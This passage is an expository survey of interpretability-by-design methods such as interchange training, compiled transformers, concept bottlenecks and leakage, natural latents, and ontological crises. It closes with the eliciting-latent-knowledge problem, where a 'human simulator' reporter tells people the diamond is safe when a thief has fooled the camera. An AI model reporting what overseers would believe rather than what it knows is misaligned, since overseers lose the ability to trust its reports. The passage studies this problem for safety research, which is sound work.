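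Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is zero, the written model is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss is a sum of non-negative terms over all pairs of inputs, so it is zero only if every term is zero. As long as a term is zero only when the two outputs match, the network and the model agree on every swap.

The guarantee is limited. Training uses only a sample of pairs, and zero loss on those doesn't guarantee zero loss on the rest. The basic objective also involves swapping only one variable at a time, so it doesn't cover swapping several together, and it doesn't restrict activations that the designer hasn't assigned to anything. Conversely, a network can satisfy the definition while its loss is above zero, as the small "and" network did after its single training step.

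### What it achieved in three tasks

Geiger and colleagues first used images with a handwritten digit in each corner. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer: 0 to 3 means the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The written model has a variable for the digit in each corner and a rule for choosing among them. They trained a standard image network on examples that left out certain digits in certain corners (the top right never held a 2, for instance), then tested it on images that contained those missing cases.

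| Training | Correct answers on test | Interchange accuracy on test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Also predicting the four digits | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Extra images with corners swapped | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange training and predicting the digits | 96.01% | 96.64% |
| Interchange training without swaps between corners | 0.09% | 16.88% |

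The last row shows where most of the improvement came from. In the successful version, the researchers also copied activations from one corner into another, so a 2 that the network had seen in the bottom left could appear in the top right. This supplied the combinations missing from the training images. Rearranging the images themselves did nearly as well, and swapping activations instead added about three percentage points.

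Their next task, ReaSCAN, is closer to the household robot. An agent on a grid receives a command such as "walk to the small red circle" and must produce the right moves. The written model identifies the target's size, colour and shape, locates it, and calculates the horizontal and vertical distances to it. The researchers assigned 25 activations to each property and 50 to each distance. They then tested the network on combinations it hadn't met in training, and counted an answer as right only if the whole sequence of actions was right:

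| Training | New colour combinations | New size combinations | New directions | Longer routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.0% | 41.7% | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Also predicting the variables | 76.9% | 39.5% | 0.0% | 9.1% |
| Interchange training | 74.1% | 65.7% | 0.3% | 10.2% |
| Both | 80.4% | 74.8% | 14.7% | 25.8% |

The combination did best on every test, but its interchange accuracy was only 12% on new directions and 8% on longer routes. A network can therefore train on the right structure and still fail to apply it in unfamiliar conditions.

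The third task was to judge whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT and assigned one variable, the logical relation between the two sentences' verb phrases, to activations in various layers. From layer 6 onwards, interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. Networks given extra training sentences instead also answered almost perfectly, but their interchange accuracy was very low. They solved the task without computing the variable in the assigned place, although they may have computed something equivalent elsewhere.

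Where the variables are placed in the network therefore matters. On the digit task, training failed when the researchers assigned the variables to layers near the output, and each corner's variable had to sit directly above that corner of the image. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which applies the method to people with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different assignments can give different results. The method isn't hard to set up on a language model. The software library *pyvene* (2024) includes a short example for layer 8 of GPT-2, but the example doesn't measure the effect on the model's general abilities.

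### Predicting the state as a second task

The tables also show the results of a simpler method, which asks the network to predict the intended state alongside its main task:

total loss = task loss + λ × (error in predicting the state)

The designer attaches a small readout to the chosen activations and trains the readout and the network together. The readout is a probe, except that training also changes the network's weights to make the readout accurate. The number λ sets how much the extra loss for the state counts relative to the task loss. For the household robot, the extra loss could be the distance between the position the readout gives and the robot's measured position.

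The prediction loss rewards the network for encoding the state, whether or not its output depends on that state. The digit results are consistent with this, since adding the loss to ordinary training did not change interchange accuracy on the test images. The prediction loss still works well in combination with swaps, because it trains the activations to encode the correct value and the swaps train the output to depend on those activations.

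### Closing other routes to the output

A network can score perfectly on its assigned activations while other activations still affect the output in ways the written model doesn't describe. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the program 3x + 2. Suppose a network has three units, A = 3x, B = x and C = 2 − x, and outputs their sum. The designer assigns the variable "3x" to A. Every swap of A gives the right result, because B and C always add up to 2. But B and C each depend on x, so if the base input is x = 1 and only B's value is swapped for its value at x = 4, the output becomes 8 instead of 5.

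Their strict version of interchange training adds a loss for this case. It also swaps activations that the designer hasn't assigned to any variable, and requires the answer to stay the same. In the example, B and C would have to stop varying with x. Gupta and colleagues compared the two methods on small transformers, which got every assigned swap right under either method. Components outside the intended mechanism often changed the output after ordinary training but had little effect after strict training.

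The strict loss covers only the inputs of the training task, so unassigned components may affect the output on unfamiliar inputs. When the researchers set such components to zero instead of swapping them, some outputs changed. Researchers widely regard that test as unreliable, but the result leaves some doubt about whether the intended mechanism fully explains the network's behavior.

### Compiling a program into weights

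Designers can also calculate a network's weights instead of training it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a program written in RASP into a transformer. RASP is a language whose operations resemble the parts of a transformer. Some change the value at each position separately, as feed-forward layers do, and others select certain positions and average their values, as attention does.

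One of their programs computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". It marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, then averages the marks up to each position. For "xacx" the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the fractions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr converts the program into a graph and works out which values each variable can take. It turns every operation into a feed-forward or attention block and assigns the blocks to layers. It then reserves separate directions in the activations for each variable and fills in the weight matrices. The network for this program has 14 activations at each position. Twelve encode the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction, and all of them can be located without a probe.

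Compiled networks use more dimensions than they need, because no two variables share space. Lindner and colleagues compressed them by training a map into fewer dimensions, with a loss that also penalized differences between each layer's output and the original. The letter-counting network still worked with six dimensions instead of 14. A network that sorts numbers stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers' outputs had an average similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 is a perfect match. The compiled network had stored each item's target position as a choice from a list of separate options, while the compressed one seemed to store it as a single number, even though the loss covered every layer.

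### Networks with a known answer

When investigators read a world-model out of an ordinary network, they have no known answer to check it against. A compiled network's mechanism is known from its source code, so they can test whether a readout method finds it. *Tracr* compares working without such a test to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object.

A test network should also resemble the networks people want to study, and compiled networks don't. Most of their weights are zero, and they never store variables in overlapping directions, which trained networks are thought to do. Gupta and colleagues therefore used strict interchange training to teach new transformers the mechanisms of compiled ones. Their collection contains 85 of these new transformers and one network for a language task. In the example they show, the weights are distributed much like those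 of an ordinarily trained network.

They then compared methods for identifying which connections in a network carry out a task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did better than a method that learns which components it can remove. A randomly drawn ACDC score was higher than a randomly drawn score from the other method about 74% of the time. Earlier comparisons, which used mechanisms that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two.

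Researchers have built other test sets in similar ways. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes one with 121 RASP programs that GPT-4 wrote. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) uses the compiler to produce many pairs of programs and weights and trains another network to translate the weights back into code.

All these networks are tiny, and each does a single job. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", and they expect nobody will ever compile a full language model this way. If a method fails on a small network whose mechanism is known, there is little reason to trust it on a large one, but success on the small network doesn't show that the method would work on the large one.

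### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck forces information to pass through variables that people have named. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) gives the example of a network that grades arthritis from X-rays. One part, g, maps the image x to a list of concepts, such as whether there are bone spurs. Another part, f, maps those concepts to a severity score:

severity = f(g(x))

Training needs a label for each concept as well as for the final answer. The two parts can learn separately, with f using the true concepts, or f can learn from the values that g predicts. Or they can learn together, with this loss:

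error in severity + λ × (error in the concepts)

Because f receives only the state, the network has to use the state to produce its output, which a state-prediction loss alone does not ensure. A doctor who sees that the network has missed a bone spur can correct that entry, and f will calculate a new score. On the tasks tested, the original models had about the same error as networks trained in the usual way.

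That depends on the list of concepts being good enough. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that strict bottlenecks often lose accuracy because they discard information that nobody put on the list. Designers can add an unlabelled channel for the remainder, but then part of the decision passes through variables that nobody has defined. (Concept values can also leak other information, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) disputes the name itself.)

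### A bottleneck in a language model

The largest test so far is Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs with about eight billion parameters. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) calls it the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Steerling-8B generates text by filling in masked words instead of always predicting the next one.

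Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that no suitable list of concepts existed for general text. They extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens. The bottleneck sits between the main network and the final layer that scores each possible word. It expresses the activations as a sum of known concepts, an unlabelled part and a remainder, so the score of a word splits exactly:

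score = (sum of the concepts' contributions) + (unlabelled part) + (remainder)

If the concept "weather" adds 2 points to the score for "rain", removing the concept lowers that score by 2 points. Users can therefore trace part of any output to named concepts and strengthen or weaken those concepts.

How much the concepts reduce performance is harder to state. Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without concepts across a thousandfold range of compute. They describe the penalty as small and fixed, but the figure they report is a small, fixed shift in the "compute-optimal scaling exponents". Such exponents normally describe how model size and training data should grow with compute, so a fixed shift in them isn't the same as a fixed loss of quality. They also report that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within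 about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the other models also differ from Steerling-8B in other ways.

These are the developer's own results. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tested the controls independently by changing Steerling-8B's predicted concept values to chosen targets. It also tried other methods on a conventional model, and concluded that such methods could not correct language models' errors.

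The design is also limited as a way to specify a world-model, because the bottleneck determines which concepts the last step reads but not how the earlier layers arrive at them. The design has no dynamics, and it gives a list of active concepts instead of whole propositions. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concept variables at several layers instead of only near the output, but the network learns those concepts during training, so there is no written list for them to match.

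### Architectures that rule models out

A designer can also choose an architecture that cannot express certain models, whatever its weights are. Suppose a network tracks the robot along a corridor of ten cells and predicts the next cell's probability from the current ones. An unrestricted linear map has 100 weights. If each prediction depends only on a cell and its two neighbours, with the same weights everywhere, there are three. Away from the ends of the corridor, the network is then translation-equivariant, which means that shifting the input shifts the prediction by the same amount:

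f(shifted x) = shifted f(x)

So what the network learns about moving in one cell also applies in the next. Image networks use the same idea, which Geiger and colleagues credit with keeping information about each corner in its own region. Even their ordinary network reached an interchange accuracy of 88.80% on the training images.

A physical law can be a constraint too. For a swinging pendulum with position q and momentum p, the designer can have the network learn a single quantity H(q, p), and calculate the motion from it:

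rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p

rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q

By the chain rule, the rate of change of H is then (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is always zero. The network conserves H no matter what it has learned, apart from rounding and the errors of simulating in finite steps. It still has to learn from data which H matches the real pendulum's energy.

Designers can verify these properties from the architecture, without probes. But the constraint has to be true of the world. A real pendulum loses energy to friction, and a network that must conserve energy can't represent this unless the designer adds a term for it. In the corridor, the three shared weights can't represent wheels that slip only on the wet patch in cell seven. The designer would have to add the state of the floor to the input.

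Transformer Programs apply a similar restriction to algorithms. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes them as transformers with discrete values and extra constraints, so that someone can translate the trained network into a readable program. Training still determines which program results, within the kind the constraints allow.

### Sparse weights

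A weaker constraint makes a network easier to read without requiring it to match a written model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code while keeping most weights at zero, so that each unit has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. The part that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it needs only nine connections.

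The method can expose a mismatch between a network and the intended model. To close a nested list in Python, a programmer would count the open brackets. The sparse network instead averages a bracket signal over all the preceding text and checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the network would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same error.

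*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that many of the nonzero weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary networks.

Sparse models are more readable, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models readable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They suggest training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. In early tests, changing the "type of quotation mark" in the sparse model and mapping that change to the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to output the other mark, though a second example worked less well.

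### Learned models with a measured error

Sometimes a designer can write down what the system must achieve but not the world-model itself. Training can then supply the model, and the designer can limit how far the model may depart from the environment. Delgrange (2026) proposes building agents this way in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*.

The designer writes a requirement in logic, such as "eventually deliver the package and never hit anyone", and software converts it into a reward. As the agent learns to earn the reward, it also learns a simplified model of its environment, which a program called a model checker can analyse. The agent chooses its actions based on the states of this model. The checker reports whether the agent meets the requirement in the model, and how closely the model matches the environment.

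Both results are necessary. Suppose the checker finds a 2% chance of a collision in the model, and the bound on the difference between model and environment is 3 percentage points. The real chance is then at most 5%. If the limit is 4%, the agent doesn't pass, even though the chance in its model is below the limit. It could choose more cautious actions, or gather data to make the model more accurate.

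Bounds of this kind already exist, including the guarantee for average error described earlier. Delgrange argues that current estimates are too cautious and usually assume that the agent keeps seeing the same kind of data. In his example, a delivery robot trained mainly in a warehouse's central corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, because the robot has never seen the forklifts that use it. Delgrange wants the agent to estimate the error separately in each region and update the estimates as it learns, so that the checker can mark the shortcut as uncertified.

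He also suggests keeping every model that fits the data so far, and accepting a change in behaviour only if it is an improvement under all of them. This works for small problems with a fixed set of data. Theoretical extensions to deep networks exist, but they don't yet include practical algorithms that use the world-model to choose actions.

Delgrange proposes that when the robot meets something new, such as a blocked corridor, a language model should write a fresh world-model as a program. The checker would look for inconsistencies and counterexamples, and the language model would revise the program before the robot used it. The paper presents no experiments on the complete system, and Delgrange acknowledges that the generated programs may be inconsistent.

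## Whether learned parts mean what the specification says

Designers can fix the structure of a world-model in advance and let a learning process fill in the contents. They may label one part "location" or "diamond" before learning starts. But learning adjusts each part to improve the model's predictions, which the label doesn't affect. Researchers disagree about how often the learned part will match its label.

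### A computer inside the simulator

The pessimistic argument starts with a designer who wants a world-model in which anyone can find the diamonds. Solomonoff induction, the most general way to learn a model, searches all possible programs and keeps those that predict the observations, giving more weight to shorter ones. The designer would not know where in those programs to look for a diamond.

So the designer writes the dynamics by hand. Let Q be a quantum-chemistry simulator, which calculates how atoms and electrons move from one moment to the next. The search can then choose only the initial state, s₀, and a "bridging law", B, which turns the simulated state at each moment into a predicted observation, such as a camera image:

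s_{t+1} = Q(s_t)

predicted observation at time t = B(s_t)

Q and B stay the same at every step, and no observations enter while the simulation runs, so s₀ has to supply whatever information the predictions need. The designer wrote Q and knows how it stores a carbon atom. A diamond in the world should therefore appear in s_t as a lattice of carbon atoms.

In the intended solution, s₀ matches the real arrangement of matter around the camera, and B computes what the camera would see. But the simulated atoms in s₀ could instead form a working computer with a prediction program in its memory. Q would move the computer's electrons by the same rules as any others, and B would read the predictions from the computer's memory. Anyone who inspected s_t would find a computer. Any representation of the diamonds would be somewhere in the data of a program that nobody wrote, which is the problem the designer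 started with.

The search might well select the computer. Q leaves out gravity and makes approximations, so even a perfect copy of the planet would gradually stop matching the observations, whereas the computer's program could include gravity. The computer could also take far less computation to simulate. The Earth contains about 10^50 atoms, while a computer weighing a few kilograms contains about 10^26, and its program could treat a distant mountain as a single object.

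A system is Turing-complete if it can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. Simulated chemistry comes close enough, since people build computers out of atoms, so for almost any prediction program there is some s₀ that runs it. This establishes that unintended solutions exist, but not that a search would find one. An exhaustive search would find one but is infeasible. A search that improved s₀ in small steps might never find one, because a partly built computer predicts nothing, so the steps towards a complete one would bring no improvement.

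The problem can also occur with simulators less powerful than a Turing-complete one. If B is unrestricted and the simulated state never repeats, B can use the state only to tell which time step it is, then look up the observation for that step in a table. In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered a mild case when they introduced a network with "memory cells" for storing information over time. Early in training, the network tended to use these cells to supply constant offsets instead.

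Convolutional image networks avoid this kind of misuse because, like the corridor network described earlier, they are translation-equivariant whatever weights training gives them. But equivariance doesn't determine what any unit represents, so a designer who labelled one unit "edge detector" would have no guarantee that it detected edges. An architecture can guarantee relations among the parts of a model, but tying a part to diamonds also requires labels, measurements or some other link to the world.

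The argument about the simulator is an untested prediction. Someone could test it with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all follow one simple rule, because some cellular automata are Turing-complete. The experimenter would generate observations from a known initial state, search for an initial state and a bridging law that reproduce them, and compare the result with the truth. If stronger searches recovered the true state less often, especially when the rule was slightly wrong, that would support the pessimists.

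### Leakage through named concepts

Concept bottlenecks, which are trained on labels for named concepts as well as on final answers, have a milder version of the problem. Their concept variables often carry information unrelated to the concept, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that supports the correct answer "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".

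Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage from concepts that should have been useless. The task was to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so both concepts were always false and a network that used only their true values would get 50% right. They first trained a network to predict the concepts, without the odd-or-even task, and then trained a second network on its outputs. The second network got 69% right.

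The concept part outputs a degree of confidence instead of a plain yes or no. Its confidence that a digit is a 4 depends on how much the digit looks like a 4, so it is higher for a 9 than for a 0. The second network can use these differences to predict the digit.

Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent conditions held, but the network had concept variables for only two of them. If those two agree, they settle the answer, and if they disagree, it depends on the missing third. Half of the "yes" cases and half of the "no" cases are therefore undecided. A random "yes" case and a random "no" case are both undecided a quarter of the time, and ranking them is then a coin toss, so the best possible chance of ranking the "yes" case higher is

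1 − ½ × ¼ = 0.875

The network scored 0.999. It had packed information about the third condition into the variables for the other two.

To measure leakage, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compare what the network's value for a concept, ĉ, reveals about the answer, y, with what the true value, c, reveals:

leakage = [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y), or zero if this is negative

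H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is how much knowing the concept reduces it. If the true concept removes 20% of the uncertainty and the network's version removes 50%, the leakage is 0.3. A similar score measures how much information two learned concepts carry about each other beyond what their true values do.

Ordinary accuracy scores don't always reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two networks with practically identical scores on the concepts and the task, then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. One network did as well as a final part trained on true concepts, while the other fell 67 percentage points short because its final part relied on information that the true values don't contain. Across eight datasets, the correlation between leakage about the answer and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

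Researchers have tried several remedies. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested one that uses dropout, which switches units off at random and averages the predictions.

| Remedy | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Train the concept part before the task | Irrelevant concepts still gave 69% accuracy | Mahinpei and colleagues |
| Add an unlabelled variable for missing concepts | It didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and leakage continued | Mahinpei and colleagues |
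| Remove correlations between the concept representations | Each one still revealed the other concepts | Mahinpei and colleagues |
| Average over random dropout | Accuracy on odd or even fell only from 67.3% to 64.9% | *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* |
| Give the concept labels more weight in training | Leakage fell, but not to zero | Parisini and colleagues |
| Train the two parts separately and round each concept to yes or no | Leakage scores close to zero | Parisini and colleagues |

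Rounding works best, although Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can carry a surprising amount of information about simple images. A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which reports a single training run for each design, a standard bottleneck scored 0.052 and a design called ECBM scored 0.002. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

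Blocking all leakage lowers accuracy if the concepts are incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes networks trained to recognise bird species with only 22 labelled concepts. A network without leakage got 47.6% right, while a leaky one with 500 extra unlabelled activations got 73.3%. The leaky network's training included an extra loss for mistakes made after all the concepts had been set to their true values. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the five most important inputs to its final layer were the same as in the network without leakage. The overlap was 4.5 between two networks without leakage trained from different random starting points, and only 2.0 when a leaky network was trained without the extra loss.

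Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the extra activations hold all the relevant information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in its own variable. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) proves that these conditions don't make corrections safe. For any concept error rate below one half, the paper constructs a case in which correcting the concept does arbitrarily large damage. The second condition holds exactly in this case, and the first fails by an amount that shrinks to zero as the error rate does. The correction changes the concept but leaves the extra activations as they were, and the final part of the model may respond badly to the new combination.

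Correcting only some of the concepts can also do harm. Suppose a robot in a corridor estimates that the left wall is 2.5 metres away and the right wall 3.5, when the true distances are 2 and 3. It steers towards the middle using the difference, which is correct at 1 metre. If someone fixes only the left distance, the difference becomes 1.5 metres. Training on fully corrected concepts doesn't prevent this, so Verghese and colleagues add a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. They report that combining the two makes such harm much rarer and smaller without reducing accuracy.

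To test whether leakage is benign in a given network, an investigator can correct random subsets of the concepts, on both ordinary and unusual inputs, and count how often the answers get worse. If this happened often, it would show that the network isn't using the concepts as their names suggest. If it were rare, people could safely correct the concepts.

### What unlabelled data cannot determine

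Concept bottlenecks have labels, but a freely trained network may have none. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that unlabelled data alone can't guarantee a disentangled representation, which has a separate variable for each underlying factor of the environment.

Suppose the robot's position has two coordinates, x and y, which vary independently and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. Define two mixed coordinates:

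u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

Rotating x and y gives new coordinates, u and v, which are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any process that produces camera images from x and y can be rewritten to start from u and v, and it will produce the same images equally often. So no number of images can show that x and y are the real coordinates. If the positions were spread evenly over a square room instead, this rotation would be detectable because it would tilt the square. But one can stretch each coordinate until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the stretching, which restores the even spread over the square. The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, and it gives infinitely many alternatives in which every new coordinate depends on every original one. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*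 (2020) points out that even infinite data wouldn't distinguish the original factors from these alternatives.

How much this matters depends on what the designer counts as a match. A linear probe can undo the simple rotation, since x = (u + v)/√2. It can't generally undo the version with stretching, so a network could encode the robot's exact position and still fail the probe.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. They found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. When settings chosen on one dataset were used on another, they did at least as well as random settings 59.3% of the time.

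The theorem applies to arbitrary data, and further assumptions can rule out the alternatives. The field of independent component analysis, which studies how to recover separate sources from mixed signals, supplies several of them:

| Assumption | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The observations are a linear mixture of independent sources, and at most one source follows a bell curve | Rotating the sources makes them dependent, so the data can reveal them up to their order and scale |
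| The sources vary differently at different times | Mixed coordinates become dependent at some of those times |
| Some pairs of observations share one factor | Only that factor stays the same within every such pair |
| Someone supplies labels | The labels pick out the intended coordinate directly |

In the robot's case, suppose x has a variance of 1 in the morning and 4 in the afternoon, while y has a variance of 1 all day. The covariance of u and v is (variance of x − variance of y)/2, which is 0 in the morning but 1.5 in the afternoon. Of all rotations of the coordinates, only x and y themselves remain independent all day. In 2016, Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka showed how changes over time can also help to identify sources after nonlinear mixing, under stronger conditions. But the assumption has to be true of the environment. If the variances of x and y always rose and fell together,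 the time of day would not help to identify x and y.

A designer can check for this problem without labels by training several networks on the same data from different random starting points. If their variables differ by more than order and scale, the data and the method haven't determined what each variable means. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since all the networks could share a bias.

### When two models must share a concept

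So far, the designer has had to force the learner's concepts to match human ones. Optimists hope that many will match anyway, because the structure of the world leads different learners to the same concepts. Ruthenis's plan to find a readable model by compression depends on this. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one learner's concept must be present in another's model.

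Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, both predict two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains them with a hidden variable Λ_A, and Bob with Λ_B. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Each learner's hidden variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once its value is known. This is called mediation.

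Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever hidden variable he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that X₁ and X₂ each determine it on their own. They call a variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy a natural latent.

Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable. This satisfies mediation, since X₁ gives no further information about X₂ once X₁ is known. Alice's variable must then be a function of X₁ and, by the same reasoning, of X₂.

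Redundancy is sufficient because it means we can write Alice's variable as both f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Given Bob's variable, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since both equal Alice's variable, it is independent of itself given Bob's. A quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. Measuring any reasonably large portion of the gas reveals the temperature, and once it is known, the detailed motions in two distant portions are nearly independent. A floor plan may not be a natural latent for the images a robot takes in a flat on Monday and Tuesday. Either day's images might be enough to work out the plan, but both sets also show the same furniture, so they aren't independent given the plan alone. The natural latent, if there is one, would have to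 include everything that lasts from one day to the next.

The theorem still works if its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias could be anything, tossed in two batches of 1,000. The second batch usually shows which side came up more often in the first, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits (a fair coin toss has one bit). Their bound then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first batch.

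The guarantee doesn't help in environments that have no interesting natural latent. It also allows Bob's version of the concept to be any function of his variable, however complicated. If Bob is a network that merely stores Monday's images, he still has Alice's concept under the theorem, even if no simple probe can find it there. However, Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that limited capacity favors representing a natural latent, because it is the smallest variable that connects the two sets of observations.

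They also cite evidence that concepts tend to converge in practice. Children learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already have the right concepts. People can merge separately trained networks, and in 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that modern networks are converging on similar representations. The board features shared by seven Othello models are further evidence of convergence. But networks trained on similar data may learn similar concepts that differ from people's.

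The hypothesis can be tested one concept at a time. Investigators could choose a concept, check that it satisfies mediation and redundancy in some data, and train networks of very different designs on that data. If simple probes could detect the concept in all of the networks, that would be good evidence for the hypothesis. If the concept met the conditions but the probes kept failing to detect it, the theorem would be of little practical use for checking a world-model.

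### When the model changes

A learned concept that matches the specification at first may stop matching it when the system learns a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose goal refers to its ontology, the states and objects in its world-model. Suppose designers give an agent a model based on classical physics and the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't basic or clearly defined objects, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning, which de Blanc calls an ontological crisis.

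He proposes translating each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one, so that the agent can evaluate a new state by applying the old goal to its translation. A good translation should let each model stand in for the other. For every action, if the agent translates a state into the old model, predicts the result there and translates it back, it should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting in the new model. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings.

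De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that there are five cells. The best translation his program found was:

| Cell in the new model | Cell in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
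| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The agent should therefore go to cell 5, as most people would expect. But suppose the original goal had been to stand in cell 3. Under the same translation, the new cell 3 is worth about 0.5 and cell 4 is worth 1, so the agent would go to cell 4. That is right if the designer meant "next to the right-hand end" and wrong if the designer meant "third from the left". The designer had no reason to distinguish these in the old model, and the translation can't recover which one they meant.

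De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It works only for models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical for large ones. The program also had to choose the best of ten runs because different runs stopped at different solutions.

His temperature example also suggests where the two sides might agree. A goal defined by the movement of atoms depends on one theory's vocabulary. But if the designers define the goal by the variable that different portions of gas have in common, then by Wentworth and Lorell's theorem the new model must also contain that variable, provided the model makes the same predictions about those portions and explains what they share. A similar definition might work for diamonds, since each part of the stone reveals the same crystal structure. Concepts like harm are less promising, because it isn't clear which separate observations would each reveal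 them.

Experiments on a network during training could show how serious the problem is. Researchers could fit a probe for a concept early on, continue training until the network predicted much better, and then fit a new probe and test both. If only the new probe worked, the network would still represent the concept, but in a different way. If neither worked, the improved network might have replaced the concept with something else.

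### A reporter that repeats what people believe

Even if the network's model contains the right concept, training may not produce a readout that reports it. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described this problem in 2021 and called it "eliciting latent knowledge". In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People train a second network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from that system's activations.

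People have to provide the training labels by looking at the camera images and saying what they think happened. At least two kinds of reporter would fit these labels. A direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, while a human simulator works out what a person looking at the images would believe and reports that.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
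|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief took the diamond openly | Empty stand | "No" | "No" |
| A thief took it and put a picture in front of the camera | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label the first two cases correctly, and both reporters agree with those labels. In the third case, people are fooled, so any label they gave would favour the human simulator. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help. Preferring simple reporters doesn't necessarily help either, because if the predictor's concepts are very different from human ones, translating them may be harder than predicting what a person would say.

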